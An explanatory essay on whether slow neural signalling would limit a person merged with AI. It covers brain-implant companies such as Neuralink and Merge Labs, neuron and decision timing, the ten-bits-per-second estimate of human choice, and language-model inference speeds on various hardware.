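# Neural speed and machine speed: does the slow brain limit a mind merged with AI?

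## What is a merged system, and why would the brain's speed limit it?

Merging with AI is the proposal that people should join their brains to AI systems, so that they become part of what the machines do instead of competing with them. Its best-known supporters are Elon Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has predicted a merger of humans and machines for decades. The usual motive is to keep people relevant. If AI systems come to outperform people at most kinds of thinking, a person who has such a system as part of their own mind might still have a say in what happens. Altman wrote in a 2017 blog post that people can either be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or work out what a successful merge looks like. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer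 and then has nothing more to do. *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) quotes Altman's post in order to attack it.

One objection to the proposal is that the brain is too slow. Neurons signal in milliseconds and people deliberate in seconds, while AI systems reason faster and can run in many copies at once. The brain would then be the slowest and least important part of the merged system, and the person would be part of the new mind but have little influence over it.

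### What people mean by merging

The word "merge" covers many arrangements. Altman has suggested that a merge might begin with people becoming close friends with a chatbot, and he told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he would love the extreme version, in which people upload their brains to the cloud (Torres collects both remarks). Kurzweil wants to merge the smartphone with the brain because he thinks external devices slow down people's access to AI, according to International Business Times' *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface*. Vance writes in *The Merge* that Silicon Valley uses the term for the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one, which he contrasts with the chat windows and agents that other people use.

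These arrangements differ in what passes between the person and the machine. A chatbot user reads and types, so everything exchanged is in words that have to be composed and read. A brain-computer interface (BCI) reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both, so it can replace the keyboard and perhaps also the screen. Further along, software might take over parts of thinking itself, such as recalling a fact or weighing two plans, and return the result so smoothly that the person would hardly notice where it came from, but nobody has built this. Uploading would go further and leave no living tissue in the system. It would require whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Torres thinks uploaded people would differ so much from biological humans that they would be a new species. An uploaded mind would have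 no slow neurons, so uploading is better seen as a way around the speed problem than as a case of it.

In the speed objection, a merged system is a person's brain and AI software coupled closely enough to work on one task as a unit. The brain is the biological part, and the AI software and hardware are the digital part.

Surgery is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of coupling. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe and then cooks dinner alone is not part of a merged system. A programmer who spends an afternoon with an AI coding agent, each building on the other's last change, comes fairly close without an implant. When Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, plays chess on his laptop, his brain and the decoding software move the cursor together, which neither could do alone, but he chooses his moves himself. He is therefore part of a merged system for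 moving the cursor but not for choosing chess moves. Vance writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain", which seems too strong for a device that turns intended movements into cursor movements.

### Neuralink and Merge Labs in 2026

Arbaugh received his implant on 28 January 2024. A surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the region of the brain that controls movement. An accident in 2016 had paralysed him from the neck down, and until the operation he used a computer by tapping the screen with a stick held in his mouth. He now moves the cursor by thinking of where it should go.

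Two more people received the implant in 2024. Neuralink counted 21 participants in January 2026 and claimed more than 30 by 25 November. That day it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to begin a "pivotal" trial in people with ALS, a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). A pivotal trial is a late-stage study whose results a company can submit when it applies to the regulator to sell a device. Permission to run the trial is not approval of the implant, as Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. The announcement gave neither the number of patients nor an end date. Across all companies, only about a hundred people had received an implanted BCI in clinical trials by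 October 2026 (Infobae, 2026, *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales*).

Neuralink measures how much information these implants carry in bits per second, where one bit is the information in a single choice between two equally likely options. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), an enthusiast site's digest of the company's posts, gives 8 to 10 bits per second as the average for an able-bodied person using a mouse. Several participants have reached that range, and one passed 10 in his first week. In October 2026 Neuralink announced a record of 11.32. Participants have also typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements that stand for letters. All of these numbers come from the company, and the best participants may not be typical. If the numbers are accurate, the implant gives a paralysed person about as much control over a computer as a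 working hand would. That is a great deal for someone who has lost the use of their hands, but an able-bodied person who hopes to keep up with AI would get roughly what a mouse already provides.

Information also flows mostly one way, from the brain to the computer. Neuralink's current implant, N1, records neural activity, and the patient still receives the computer's output through the eyes and ears. The company's planned visual implant, Blindsight, would work in the other direction. A camera mounted on glasses would capture the scene, and the implant would stimulate the visual cortex in a matching pattern, bypassing the eyes and optic nerves. Musk has compared what the first users would see to Atari graphics. He says the first implantation will come soon, but Infobae's *Elon Musk confirma que “pronto” llegará el chip cerebral de Neuralink* (2026) notes that Neuralink had reported none in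 a human as of November 2026. To think jointly with an AI system through implants alone, a person would need both directions at once, with much finer detail than coarse shapes and cursor movements.

Merge Labs aims more directly at this kind of joint thinking. The company announced itself on 15 January 2026 with $252 million in funding. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) linked the launch to a wider expectation in Silicon Valley that AI will become so advanced that people will be willing, and perhaps compelled, to augment their brains. OpenAI joined the funding round and explained why in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), which describes the company as a research laboratory whose long-term mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence, with interfaces that work at "much higher bandwidth" than existing ones. Altman is a co-founder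 in a personal capacity, alongside the technology entrepreneurs Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig and the researchers Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman.

Aflalo and Norman came from Forest Neurotech, a non-profit they founded in 2023 with the engineer Will Biederman to explore using ultrasound to reach the brain. Its team had already tested the technology on patients in Los Angeles and picked up brain signals connected with hearing. Shapiro, in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, says the founders believe they can reach many more neurons than existing devices do, with much less invasive hardware. As of October 2026, Merge Labs had not publicly said what clinical or commercial uses it has in mind. It has the more ambitious goal but is still at the research stage, while the company with patients has a device that works very well as a replacement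 for a mouse.

### Two claims about a slow brain

The speed objection is easy to accept, partly because it combines two claims. It says that the biological part of a merged system would be the slowest part (the speed claim) and also the least consequential (the consequence claim). We can test the speed claim by timing brains and AI systems on comparable work, but testing the consequence claim means asking how different the results would be if the person had chosen differently or had not been there.

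"Slow" can mean high latency or low throughput. Latency is the delay between a signal or question and the response to it. Throughput is the amount of work or information a system handles per second, whatever the delay. A delivery van full of disks has high throughput and high latency. If the van carries 1,000 disks of 20 terabytes each and takes ten hours to arrive, it delivers 20,000 terabytes in 36,000 seconds, or about 4.4 terabits per second. That is more than 4,000 times the capacity of a one-gigabit home internet connection. But a yes-or-no question sent by van would take twenty hours to answer, ten in each direction, while the home connection would return the answer in a fraction of a second.

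Ten vans driving at the same time carry ten times the data in the same ten hours. This is parallel work, because no van has to wait for another. But if the sender can't decide what to load next until the recipient has looked at the last load and sent back a reply, each round trip is a serial step, an operation that cannot start until the one before it has finished. Twelve round trips of 20 hours each take ten days, and adding more vans would not shorten that time.

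Both distinctions matter for a brain joined to AI. The digital part can run as many copies of one AI model working in parallel, but nobody can copy the biological part this way. Copies raise throughput, but they finish a job sooner only to the extent that the job can be split into pieces. So someone who says the brain is slower might mean that it takes longer to answer one question, or that it gets through less work per second than all the copies combined. Either could be true without the other, and one might limit a merged system while the other barely affects it.

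The difference between throughput and latency also matters for what an interface company can promise. The bandwidth that OpenAI talks about is throughput, the amount of information sent per second. Raising it would remove some of the waiting, since a person who needs a minute to type a paragraph could send it sooner, but it wouldn't shorten the time they spend making up their mind. An interface that used ultrasound to track blood flow might even have a longer delay in exchange for covering more of the brain, because blood flow changes much more slowly than neurons fire.

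The consequence claim doesn't follow from any of this, at least not directly. Suppose that in the twelve exchanges, the recipient takes a full day to study each load before replying. She is now the slowest part of the operation, but she also determines what goes into every van after the first. Her slowness delays the others only because they have to wait for her reply. This creates some tension within the objection, because a brain can slow a merged system only while the system waits for it, and therefore still depends on it.

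I don't think this disposes of the worry, though.

A clerk who must sign every loading sheet, and always does, delays the vans without changing what they carry. The delay also gives whoever runs the system a reason to consult the brain less often. OpenAI expects high-bandwidth interfaces to rely on AI software that can interpret a person's intent from limited and noisy signals. Each correct guess would save the person some effort and the system some time, but it would also move a little of the deciding from the brain to the software. Competition could have the same effect if rivals do without what the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy calls the "biological bottleneck". On this version of the objection, slowness makes the brain irrelevant gradually, through many small decisions not to wait for it. Even a brain that answered instantly would lose influence if the software's judgement were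 reliably better.

People who take the objection seriously have four answers. They can widen the interface so that more information passes between brain and software each second, as Musk proposes, though the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that the brain's own processing would remain the limit. They can speed up the brain tissue or replace it with something faster. They can accept that the person will be slow but keep them in charge, and let the software work between their decisions. Or they can give up on merging and look for another way to keep a human say in what AI systems do.

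## How fast do neurons signal, and how long does a thought take?

The claim that the brain is slow is about the whole brain, but the usual evidence for it comes from single neurons. A neuron is a cell that adds up the electrical effects of other cells on it and sends a signal if the total is large enough. Passing a signal from one neuron to the next takes roughly 5 to 30 milliseconds (thousandths of a second). A thought consists of a great many of these steps, some in sequence and far more in parallel, and takes from a few tenths of a second to many minutes.

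### From one neuron to the next

A neuron in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, receives signals from thousands of other neurons. Each signal typically shifts the voltage across the cell's membrane by less than a millivolt, and the neuron fires when the voltage has risen by about 15 millivolts. Because the membrane leaks charge, each shift fades unless others arrive soon after. The membrane time constant, τ, is the time it takes for a shift to fade to about 37 percent of its original size. In cortical neurons, it is usually around 10 to 20 milliseconds.

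A neuron can respond faster than that if its input is strong. Suppose a steady input would eventually raise the voltage by V, and the neuron fires once the voltage has risen by T. It then fires after a time t = τ × ln(V / (V − T)). With a τ of 10 milliseconds and a threshold of 15 millivolts, an input that would eventually produce 20 millivolts makes the neuron fire after about 14 milliseconds. An input three times as strong makes it fire after about 3 milliseconds. So the wait at this stage depends mostly on how many other neurons fire at nearly the same moment.

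When the voltage reaches the threshold, channels in the membrane open, and the voltage shoots up and falls back within about a millisecond. This pulse is called a spike, or action potential. A neuron's spikes are all nearly the same size, so the information they carry depends on their timing, which can be very precise. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024), a survey by neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, cites recordings in which a single optic nerve fibre marked the arrival of a visual feature to within a millisecond.

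The spike then travels down the axon, the neuron's output fibre. Conduction speed varies more than anything else in the sequence. Thin axons without insulation carry spikes at about a metre per second or less, so a signal takes a millisecond or more to reach a neuron one millimetre away. Axons wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulator, are much faster. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives 120 metres per second as the upper limit, in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. Only the fastest fibres to and from the muscles come near that limit, and most long axons inside the brain are well below it. A spike travelling the 15 centimetres or so from the front of the brain to the back takes 15 milliseconds at 10 metres per second, and would take just over one millisecond at 120.

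At most synapses, the junctions between neurons, the spike can't cross directly. When it reaches the tip of the axon, calcium flows in and causes tiny packets of a chemical transmitter to empty into the gap. The transmitter drifts across and opens channels on the other side, which begins to shift the next neuron's voltage. At body temperature, all this takes less than a millisecond.

A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to pass between neighbouring neurons if the input is strong and 15 or 20 if it is weak. A long axon can add another 10 or 15. These are round textbook values, and they differ a good deal between types of neuron. Integrating inputs and travelling along the axon take up most of the time, while the spike and the synapse are quick.

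Bostrom puts a neuron's peak firing rate at about 200 spikes a second, or 200 hertz, compared with a microprocessor's two billion cycles a second. Some specialised neurons fire faster. The average rate in the cortex is far lower, typically a few spikes a second according to Zheng and Meister, who cite Peter Lennie's *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (2003). Lennie's own estimate for the human cortex was about one spike every six seconds.

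These low firing rates limit a single neuron's throughput, but they don't measure how long a signal takes. That latency depends on delays at the membrane, along the axon and at the synapse. A neuron that fires four times a second averages 250 milliseconds between spikes, but it can still fire within a few milliseconds of a sudden input. The next cell doesn't have to wait for a second spike from that neuron, because it receives spikes from thousands of others in the meantime.

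### Why evolution did not build faster neurons

Spikes use a lot of energy. Each one lets sodium into the cell, and molecular pumps use ATP, the cell's fuel, to push it out again. In *An Energy Budget for Signaling in the Grey Matter of the Brain* (2001), David Attwell and Simon Laughlin calculated how much energy signalling uses in rodent grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's cell bodies and synapses. At an average of four spikes a second, the spikes themselves took 47 percent of the signalling energy, and their effects on the receiving neurons took another 34 percent. Both amounts grow with the firing rate, so doubling the rate would raise the total signalling energy by about four fifths. Lennie did a similar calculation for the human cortex and concluded that its energy supply might allow fewer than 1 percent of neurons to be strongly active at once.

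Energy use per unit of information is also high. *Brain activity and cognition* reports that Laughlin and other colleagues had earlier measured it in the visual system of blowflies, which used about 10,000 molecules of ATP per bit. The amount may be very different in other cells and brain regions.

Shortening the integration stage would also take energy. The time constant, τ, is the membrane's resistance multiplied by its capacitance, or ability to store charge. A cell could halve τ by keeping about twice as many channels open, which halves the resistance. But then twice as much current would leak through the membrane, and the pumps would use twice as much energy to reverse the leak, even when the neuron isn't signaling.

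Faster axons take up more space. In axons with myelin, speed rises roughly in proportion to diameter, at about 6 metres per second for each micrometre (thousandth of a millimetre). An axon that carried spikes at 120 metres per second would therefore have to be about 20 micrometres thick. Because cross-section grows with the square of the diameter, it would fill 400 times as much space per centimetre of length as a one-micrometre axon. A brain wired entirely with such thick axons would be enormous, and the longer distances would cancel part of the gain in speed.

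Mammalian brain volume grew several thousandfold over evolution, so distances inside the largest brains are roughly fifteen times those in the smallest. Yet the brain's main rhythms, the regular rises and falls in the activity of large groups of neurons, have similar frequencies across mammals. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, reports an explanation from neuroscientists György Buzsáki, Nikos Logothetis and Wolf Singer, who think a small population of thick, fast axons makes up for the extra distance.

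Faster signaling takes more energy and space, but that doesn't explain why animals didn't evolve more of it anyway. Buzsáki has suggested that muscles limit how fast a brain is useful. The proteins that make muscles contract are broadly the same across mammals, so commands from the brain have to arrive within similar windows of time whatever the size of the animal. If he is right, an animal whose brain ran ten times faster would have gained little, because its muscles could not have kept up. Jiang presents this as a provocative possibility, and the comparison between species can't settle it, because muscles and brain rhythms might both have stayed the same for some other reason. But it does fit the rest of the evidence, none of which suggests that evolution was selecting for the fastest possible thought.

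Conduction speed also limits how large a brain can be if its parts are to work closely together. Bostrom asks what size would allow a signal to travel between any two points and back in less than 10 milliseconds. At 120 metres per second, a signal covers 0.6 metres in the 5 milliseconds available each way. The brain would therefore have to fit inside a sphere 0.6 metres across, which has a volume of about 0.113 cubic metres.

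That is more than eighty times the volume of a human brain, but the calculation uses the top speed for every axon and leaves out the time taken by synapses and integration along the way. At 10 metres per second, the sphere shrinks to 5 centimetres across, which is smaller than a human brain. A signal therefore can't make the round trip between distant regions of a real brain in 10 milliseconds, except perhaps over its few fastest axons. At the speed of light, the sphere would be 1,500 kilometres across. Bostrom compares the electronic system to a dwarf planet, though the volume he gives for it is about a third of the one calculated here.

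### Fewer than a hundred steps

In *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982), the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard argued that the brain must rely on huge numbers of neurons working in parallel, because neurons are too slow for long chains of serial steps. A neuron needs a few milliseconds for its basic operation, and people do complicated things, such as recognising a friend's face, in a few hundred milliseconds. Half a second has time for only 100 serial steps at 5 milliseconds each, or 50 at 10 milliseconds each. Programs of that period worked very differently, needing millions of steps for tasks of this kind. Bostrom repeats the argument and thinks that the real number of steps in a second's thought may be only a few dozen.

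The argument limits how many steps a quick thought can take in sequence, but not how much the brain can do in each step. A hundred steps can still involve a great deal of computation, because millions of neurons take part and each combines thousands of inputs in a single step, which would take a processor many instructions. Longer thoughts also have room for more steps. Ten minutes of concentration allows 60,000 at 10 milliseconds each, although later experiments on attention suggest that the brain can't use them as freely as a computer would.

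Simon Thorpe, Denis Fize and Catherine Marlot timed one quick thought in *Speed of Processing in the Human Visual System* (1996). They showed volunteers unfamiliar photographs for 20 milliseconds each and asked them to release a button if the picture contained an animal and to keep holding it if it didn't. The volunteers were right about 94 percent of the time. Their median reaction time was 445 milliseconds, but electrodes on the scalp showed that the brain had sorted the pictures much earlier. On average, the recordings for pictures with and without animals began to differ about 150 milliseconds after the picture appeared.

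Some of those 150 milliseconds pass inside the eye. Cones, the light-sensitive cells used for daytime vision, are slow even for neurons. Zheng and Meister note that a cone's voltage can change only about 20 times a second. The signal then goes from the retina through a relay in the thalamus, deep in the brain, and through several visual areas of the cortex. If that makes about ten stages, each has 10 to 15 milliseconds, enough for most neurons to fire once or twice. This agrees well with the handover times for single cells and adds a different kind of evidence for the hundred-step argument.

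The scalp recordings show that by 150 milliseconds the volunteers' brain activity depended on whether the picture contained an animal, but they don't prove that the volunteers had decided by then. Reaching a decision, sending it to the hand and moving the finger took about another 300 milliseconds. Still, slow neurons sorted unfamiliar photographs impressively quickly, at a time when no computer could do it reliably at any speed.

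### One decision at a time

Decisions take longer when a person has to match several possible signals with different responses. In *On the Rate of Gain of Information* (1952), William Hick had participants watch two to ten lamps and make the movement assigned to whichever one lit up. Their reaction times, in the hundreds of milliseconds, rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps. A year later, Ray Hyman repeated the experiment with the choices expressed in bits and found that reaction time increased linearly with the number of bits. For n equally likely choices, the reaction time is a + b × log₂(n), where a is the time the task would take without a choice and b is the time added by each bit.

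Zheng and Meister give the rate in these experiments as about 5 bits per second, which makes b about 200 milliseconds per bit. Going from two lamps to eight adds two bits, so it should slow people down by about 0.4 seconds. But the slope flattens with practice, and it is very shallow when signal and response go together naturally, as when people press a key with whichever finger has just felt a vibration.

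A second decision may also have to wait for the first. If two signals come in quick succession and each needs its own response, the second response is late, and the closer together the signals are, the later it is. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. Harold Pashler reviewed the experiments in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (1994) and argued that the delay occurs because people can't select two responses at once. They can perceive the second signal while they are still busy with the first, and they can carry out the first movement while they are choosing the second.

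Suppose each of two tasks takes 100 milliseconds to perceive, 150 to choose and 100 to carry out, or 350 on its own. The second signal comes 50 milliseconds after the first. The person has perceived it by 150 milliseconds, but the first choice isn't finished until 250, so the second choice starts 100 milliseconds late and the second reaction takes 450. If a harder first choice takes 50 milliseconds longer, the second response also comes 50 milliseconds later. If the second signal is a little harder to see, the second response comes no later, because the person does the extra perceiving while the second choice would have been waiting anyway.

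Experiments have found both effects, which is strong evidence for a queue at the point of choosing but weaker evidence that the queue is unavoidable. Long practice can greatly shrink the delay for some pairs of simple tasks. Some psychologists think that people can overlap the tasks, and that the delay arises because they divide a limited capacity between them or hold one back as a strategy.

Noticing things involves a similar delay. When two targets appear in a rapid stream of letters, people often miss the second if it comes 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first, an effect called the attentional blink. *Artificial Stupidity*, a 2020 paper on human cognitive limits that designers might build into AI, lists it as one of three essential bottlenecks, along with visual short-term memory and the refractory period. Conscious access, the point at which a person can report what they have seen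 and use it freely, seems to come about 200 to 500 milliseconds after the stimulus, though neuroscientists disagree about which brain signal marks it. Thorpe's volunteers had probably done much of their sorting before they were conscious of what they had seen.

Deliberation consists of many short episodes of this kind. A reader's eyes rest on each spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and take in seven to nine letters, according to Zheng and Meister. A memory contestant memorising a deck of cards has to recognise each card, store it and fit it into a story, and switches between these operations every few tenths of a second. At three or four operations a second, ten seconds of thought would hold 30 or 40 of them. This count is rough because there is no agreed definition of a single mental operation, but it helps explain why weighing two plans takes many seconds although a neuron needs only milliseconds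 to signal. Even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another, though following several lines at once would give them a huge advantage.

Slow neurons do not explain why people have to think about one thing at a time. Zheng and Meister point to a realistic simulation of a simple decision that needed only 2,000 neurons, so hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. AlexNet, an early neural network for recognising images, had 650,000 artificial neurons, about as many as there are neurons in a few square millimetres of cortex. The human prefrontal cortex, the region at the front of the brain most closely linked to planning, has as many neurons as about 5,000 fruit flies, each of which can navigate, court and fight. With so many neurons available, it is strange that people can't make two easy choices at the same moment.

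One possible explanation for why we think one thought at a time is that the first brains evolved to steer an animal towards food. An animal can be in only one place and move in only one direction at a time, so it had no use for a brain that pursued several paths at once, and human thought may have inherited this design. Zheng and Meister discuss the idea but don't think it identifies what in the brain's wiring prevents parallel thought. Meister told Scientific American that the inability to have many thoughts in parallel is "a deep mystery that almost nothing is known about". Thought is therefore slow for two separate reasons. Slow neurons limit the speed of each operation, and the operations that matter most for decisions have to happen one at a time.

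### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister tried to express the pace of human behaviour as one number. They consider what a person could do in the next second and how likely each action is. They measure this uncertainty as entropy, H = −Σ p × log₂(p), where p is the probability of each action and the sum runs over all of them. With 1,024 equally likely actions, H is 10 bits. They then subtract the variation that has nothing to do with the task, such as a blink or a slightly harder keystroke. The remainder is the rate at which the person's choices determine the result.

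Their main example is a typist copying a handwritten manuscript. An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, which is ten keystrokes a second at five characters to a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit on average, compared with almost 5 bits if all 26 letters were equally likely. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits per second. In an interview with The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, Meister said this means the typist could produce on the order of 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. Typists depend on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when they have to copy random characters.

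This measures throughput, and a typist takes longer than a tenth of a second to react to a letter. Skilled typists read several characters ahead of their fingers, so they perceive one letter while typing another. If they had to wait for each letter to appear before choosing a key, as people did in Hick's experiment, they would type far more slowly.

Other activities give similar numbers. Someone solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded inspects the cube first and has to take in one of about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, which is about 65 bits. In a recent record, the inspection took 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Turning the cube took only a little longer, which suggests that slow hands don't limit the rate.

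| Activity | Bits per second (Zheng and Meister's estimates) |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Choosing between signals in the laboratory | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the top level | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Moving the arm quickly between targets | 10 to 12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before a blindfold solve | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
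| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising drawings of objects | 30 to 50 |

The highest estimate is ten times the lowest, so "ten bits per second" is an order of magnitude, not a constant. Some of the spread comes from the methods. The rate for speaking is three times the rate for listening partly because, as Zheng and Meister acknowledge, the underlying study left in much of the redundancy of language. The figure for recognising objects comes from a 1956 experiment in which people saw 16 drawings for half a second and most could name two. Two nouns from a vocabulary of a thousand make about 20 bits, or 40 bits per second over half a second. But the participants may have kept processing the drawings after they disappeared, in which case the true rate was lower.

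In a 2026 paper, *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people using the mouse reached between 4.8 and 6.4 bits per second, depending on the task and its difficulty. That is lower than the 8 to 10 that Tesla Mag gives for mouse users in Neuralink's test, probably in part because the tests differ. All these values are within about a factor of two of Zheng and Meister's number.

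Zheng and Meister are puzzled that this rate is so low compared with the rate at which information enters the brain. They estimate that a single cone in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the six million cones of one eye have a capacity of about 1.6 gigabits per second. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each fires 50 times a second and each spike carries 2 bits, the nerve carries at most about 100 megabits per second. A single neuron in the cortex, firing a few times a second, can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as a whole person does when typing. They call the ratio of sensory input to behavioural output the sifting number and estimate it at about 100 million.

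These estimates of capacity are much less certain than the behavioural ones. *The restless brain*, a 2015 review, reports that about a million bits per second leave the retina through the optic nerve, a hundredth of the figure above, and that 10,000 reach the main input layer of the visual cortex. It also cites estimates of 100 bits per second or less for conscious awareness. With either figure for the optic nerve, the brain takes in far more information than a person can act on, and it discards most of it before the person makes a decision.

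### What the estimate leaves out

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in a 2025 reply that ten bits per second covers only part of what the brain does. Sauerbrei had already made the point to The New York Times (2024) when the survey came out. Standing, walking and recovering from a trip all depend on a constant flow of signals between brain and body that people never notice. If you include them, he said, "you're going to end up with a vastly higher bit rate". But he found Zheng and Meister's argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

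Paradromics, a company that develops BCIs, estimates that describing the body's changing posture takes about 465 bits per second. The estimate divides the body into 14 major joint groups, allows each one ten possible positions (3.3 bits), and updates them all ten times a second. This overstates the rate by treating every joint as independent of the others and of its own position a tenth of a second earlier. But it also leaves out detail, since ten positions per joint is very coarse and the body can move in more than 200 separate ways. Although the figure is unreliable, it shows that describing posture takes far more than 10 bits per second.

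Zheng and Meister would deliberately leave most of this out, because small differences in posture rarely change whether a task succeeds. Jiang, who accepts their number as a measure of high-level choices, explains how a complicated movement can require few decisions. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides a few times a second which face to turn. Each turn also involves gripping the cube, coordinating muscles and correcting for what the fingers feel, but practised routines in the brain and spinal cord handle this without further decisions. Similarly, a few words can convey a lot in conversation because the listener already knows the language, the speaker and what they were just talking about.

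So the two sides disagree less than it may seem. Ten bits per second is a reasonable estimate of how fast people make deliberate choices, but not of everything the brain does. The choices matter more for a merged system, because a person who joins their brain to an AI system to have a say in what it does would contribute goals and judgements. The signals that control the person's balance would be of little use to the system.

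Bits per second can mislead even as a measure of choosing, because it doesn't measure the work behind a choice. A chess position often has about 30 legal moves, so picking one conveys at most about 5 bits. A grandmaster who thinks for five minutes before moving has a throughput of less than 0.02 bits per second. That is hundreds of times lower than the typist's, but it doesn't mean she contributes less to the game than the typist does to the manuscript.

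People may also think faster than their behaviour reveals. Jiang points out that the existing measurements all come from people using their natural bodies and a fixed way of responding, so they can't exclude a faster internal stream of plans or ideas that never reaches the hands or the mouth. The blindfold solver offers some evidence against such a stream, since taking in the cube was about as slow as turning it. But some evidence suggests that parts of the brain can run faster than behaviour, because an animal's brain can replay a remembered route more quickly than the animal originally walked it. Nobody has yet measured whether people have a faster stream of conscious thought, or how fast it might be.

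## How fast do AI systems reason, singly and in parallel copies?

Bostrom's microprocessor runs at two billion cycles a second, but neither a cycle nor a neural spike is a thought. In one cycle, each arithmetic unit on a chip performs a very small operation, such as multiplying two numbers. A language model needs tens of billions of these operations to produce one token, the unit of text it writes at each step (about three quarters of an English word). In 2026, the most capable models typically wrote between 50 and 200 tokens a second. On special hardware, a smaller model passed 1,000 tokens a second and a very small one passed 17,000. A company with enough chips could also run thousands of copies of a model at once.

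### One token at a time

A language model consists mostly of weights, or parameters, which are numbers set during training. To write a token, the computer passes the text so far through the model's layers. Each layer multiplies its input by some of the weights and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Each token depends on the one before, so 1,000 tokens normally take 1,000 serial steps.

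For each token, a model does about two operations per weight it uses, a multiplication and an addition. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which contain many groups of weights but use only a few for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose final version came out in August 2026, has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token, which takes about 98 billion operations. A chip that ran at two billion cycles a second and did one operation per cycle would need 49 seconds per token. AI chips do so many operations in each cycle that they reach several quadrillion a second. At five quadrillion a second, the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.02 milliseconds.

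If arithmetic were the only limit, the model could write 50,000 tokens a second. But the processor has too little storage of its own to hold the weights, so it has to read all the active ones from memory chips beside it for each new token. If B is the number of bytes it reads per token and W is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, the time per token, t, is at least B / W. With 49 billion active parameters at one byte each and a bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second, t is at least 6.1 milliseconds. That allows at most 163 tokens a second on one chip, and the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time.

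Storing the weights less precisely can raise this limit. With weights of half a byte each, the chip could generate up to 327 tokens a second, but rounding the weights too coarsely makes the model worse.

Engineers can also get more than one token out of each pass through a model. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2023), by Yaniv Leviathan, Matan Kalman and Yossi Matias, describes a method in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. If the small model predicts k tokens and each is right with probability a, a pass produces (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a) tokens on average. With four predictions that are each right 80 percent of the time, a pass produces about 3.4 tokens. The speedup is smaller than this because running the small model also takes time, and it shrinks when the text is hard to predict.

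A model with 1.6 trillion parameters won't fit in one chip's memory, so its operators have to split it over several. They can put a slice of every layer on each chip. Sixteen chips then each read a sixteenth of the active weights at once, which takes 0.38 milliseconds per token. But each chip has only part of each layer's result, and the chips must exchange and combine these parts before the next layer can start. Suppose the model has 60 layers, each layer needs two exchanges, and an exchange takes 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). The exchanges add 1.2 milliseconds per token however fast the chips read. Sixteen chips would then write about 630 tokens a second, nearly four times as many as one chip. Sixty-four chips would write about 770, only 22 percent more than sixteen.

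Operators can also put different layers on different chips. The chips then exchange data far less often, but each token must pass through them in turn, so it arrives no sooner. The advantage is that the first chip can start on another user's text as soon as it finishes its part of yours.

### The fastest hardware

The largest gains in speed have come from storing a model's weights closer to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Cerebras makes a chip 57 times the size of Nvidia's H100, with 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory. When the company opened its service to the public, the software developer Willison (2024) reported in *Cerebras Inference* that it ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 at 1,800 tokens a second and the 70-billion-parameter version at 450. At two bytes per parameter, the smaller version fits on one chip, while the larger needs at least four.

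OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) announced a programming model that runs on Cerebras chips at more than 1,000 tokens a second. *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (Edwards, 2026) put this at roughly 15 times the speed of its predecessor. Codex-Spark is a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, so the hardware does not explain the whole difference. OpenAI still describes ordinary graphics processors (GPUs) as the cheapest way to produce tokens for most uses.

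The Canadian company Taalas has gone further by building the model's weights into the chip's circuits, so the chip doesn't need to fetch them from memory. Taalas reports that its first chip, HC1, runs the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at more than 17,000 tokens a second per user, or about one token every 59 microseconds. The company measured this itself, but kaitchup, who has worked for Taalas as a contractor, confirms in *Taalas HC1* that the public demonstration returns thousands of tokens seemingly instantly. He also says that rounding the weights to between 3 and 6 bits clearly hurt the quality of the output.

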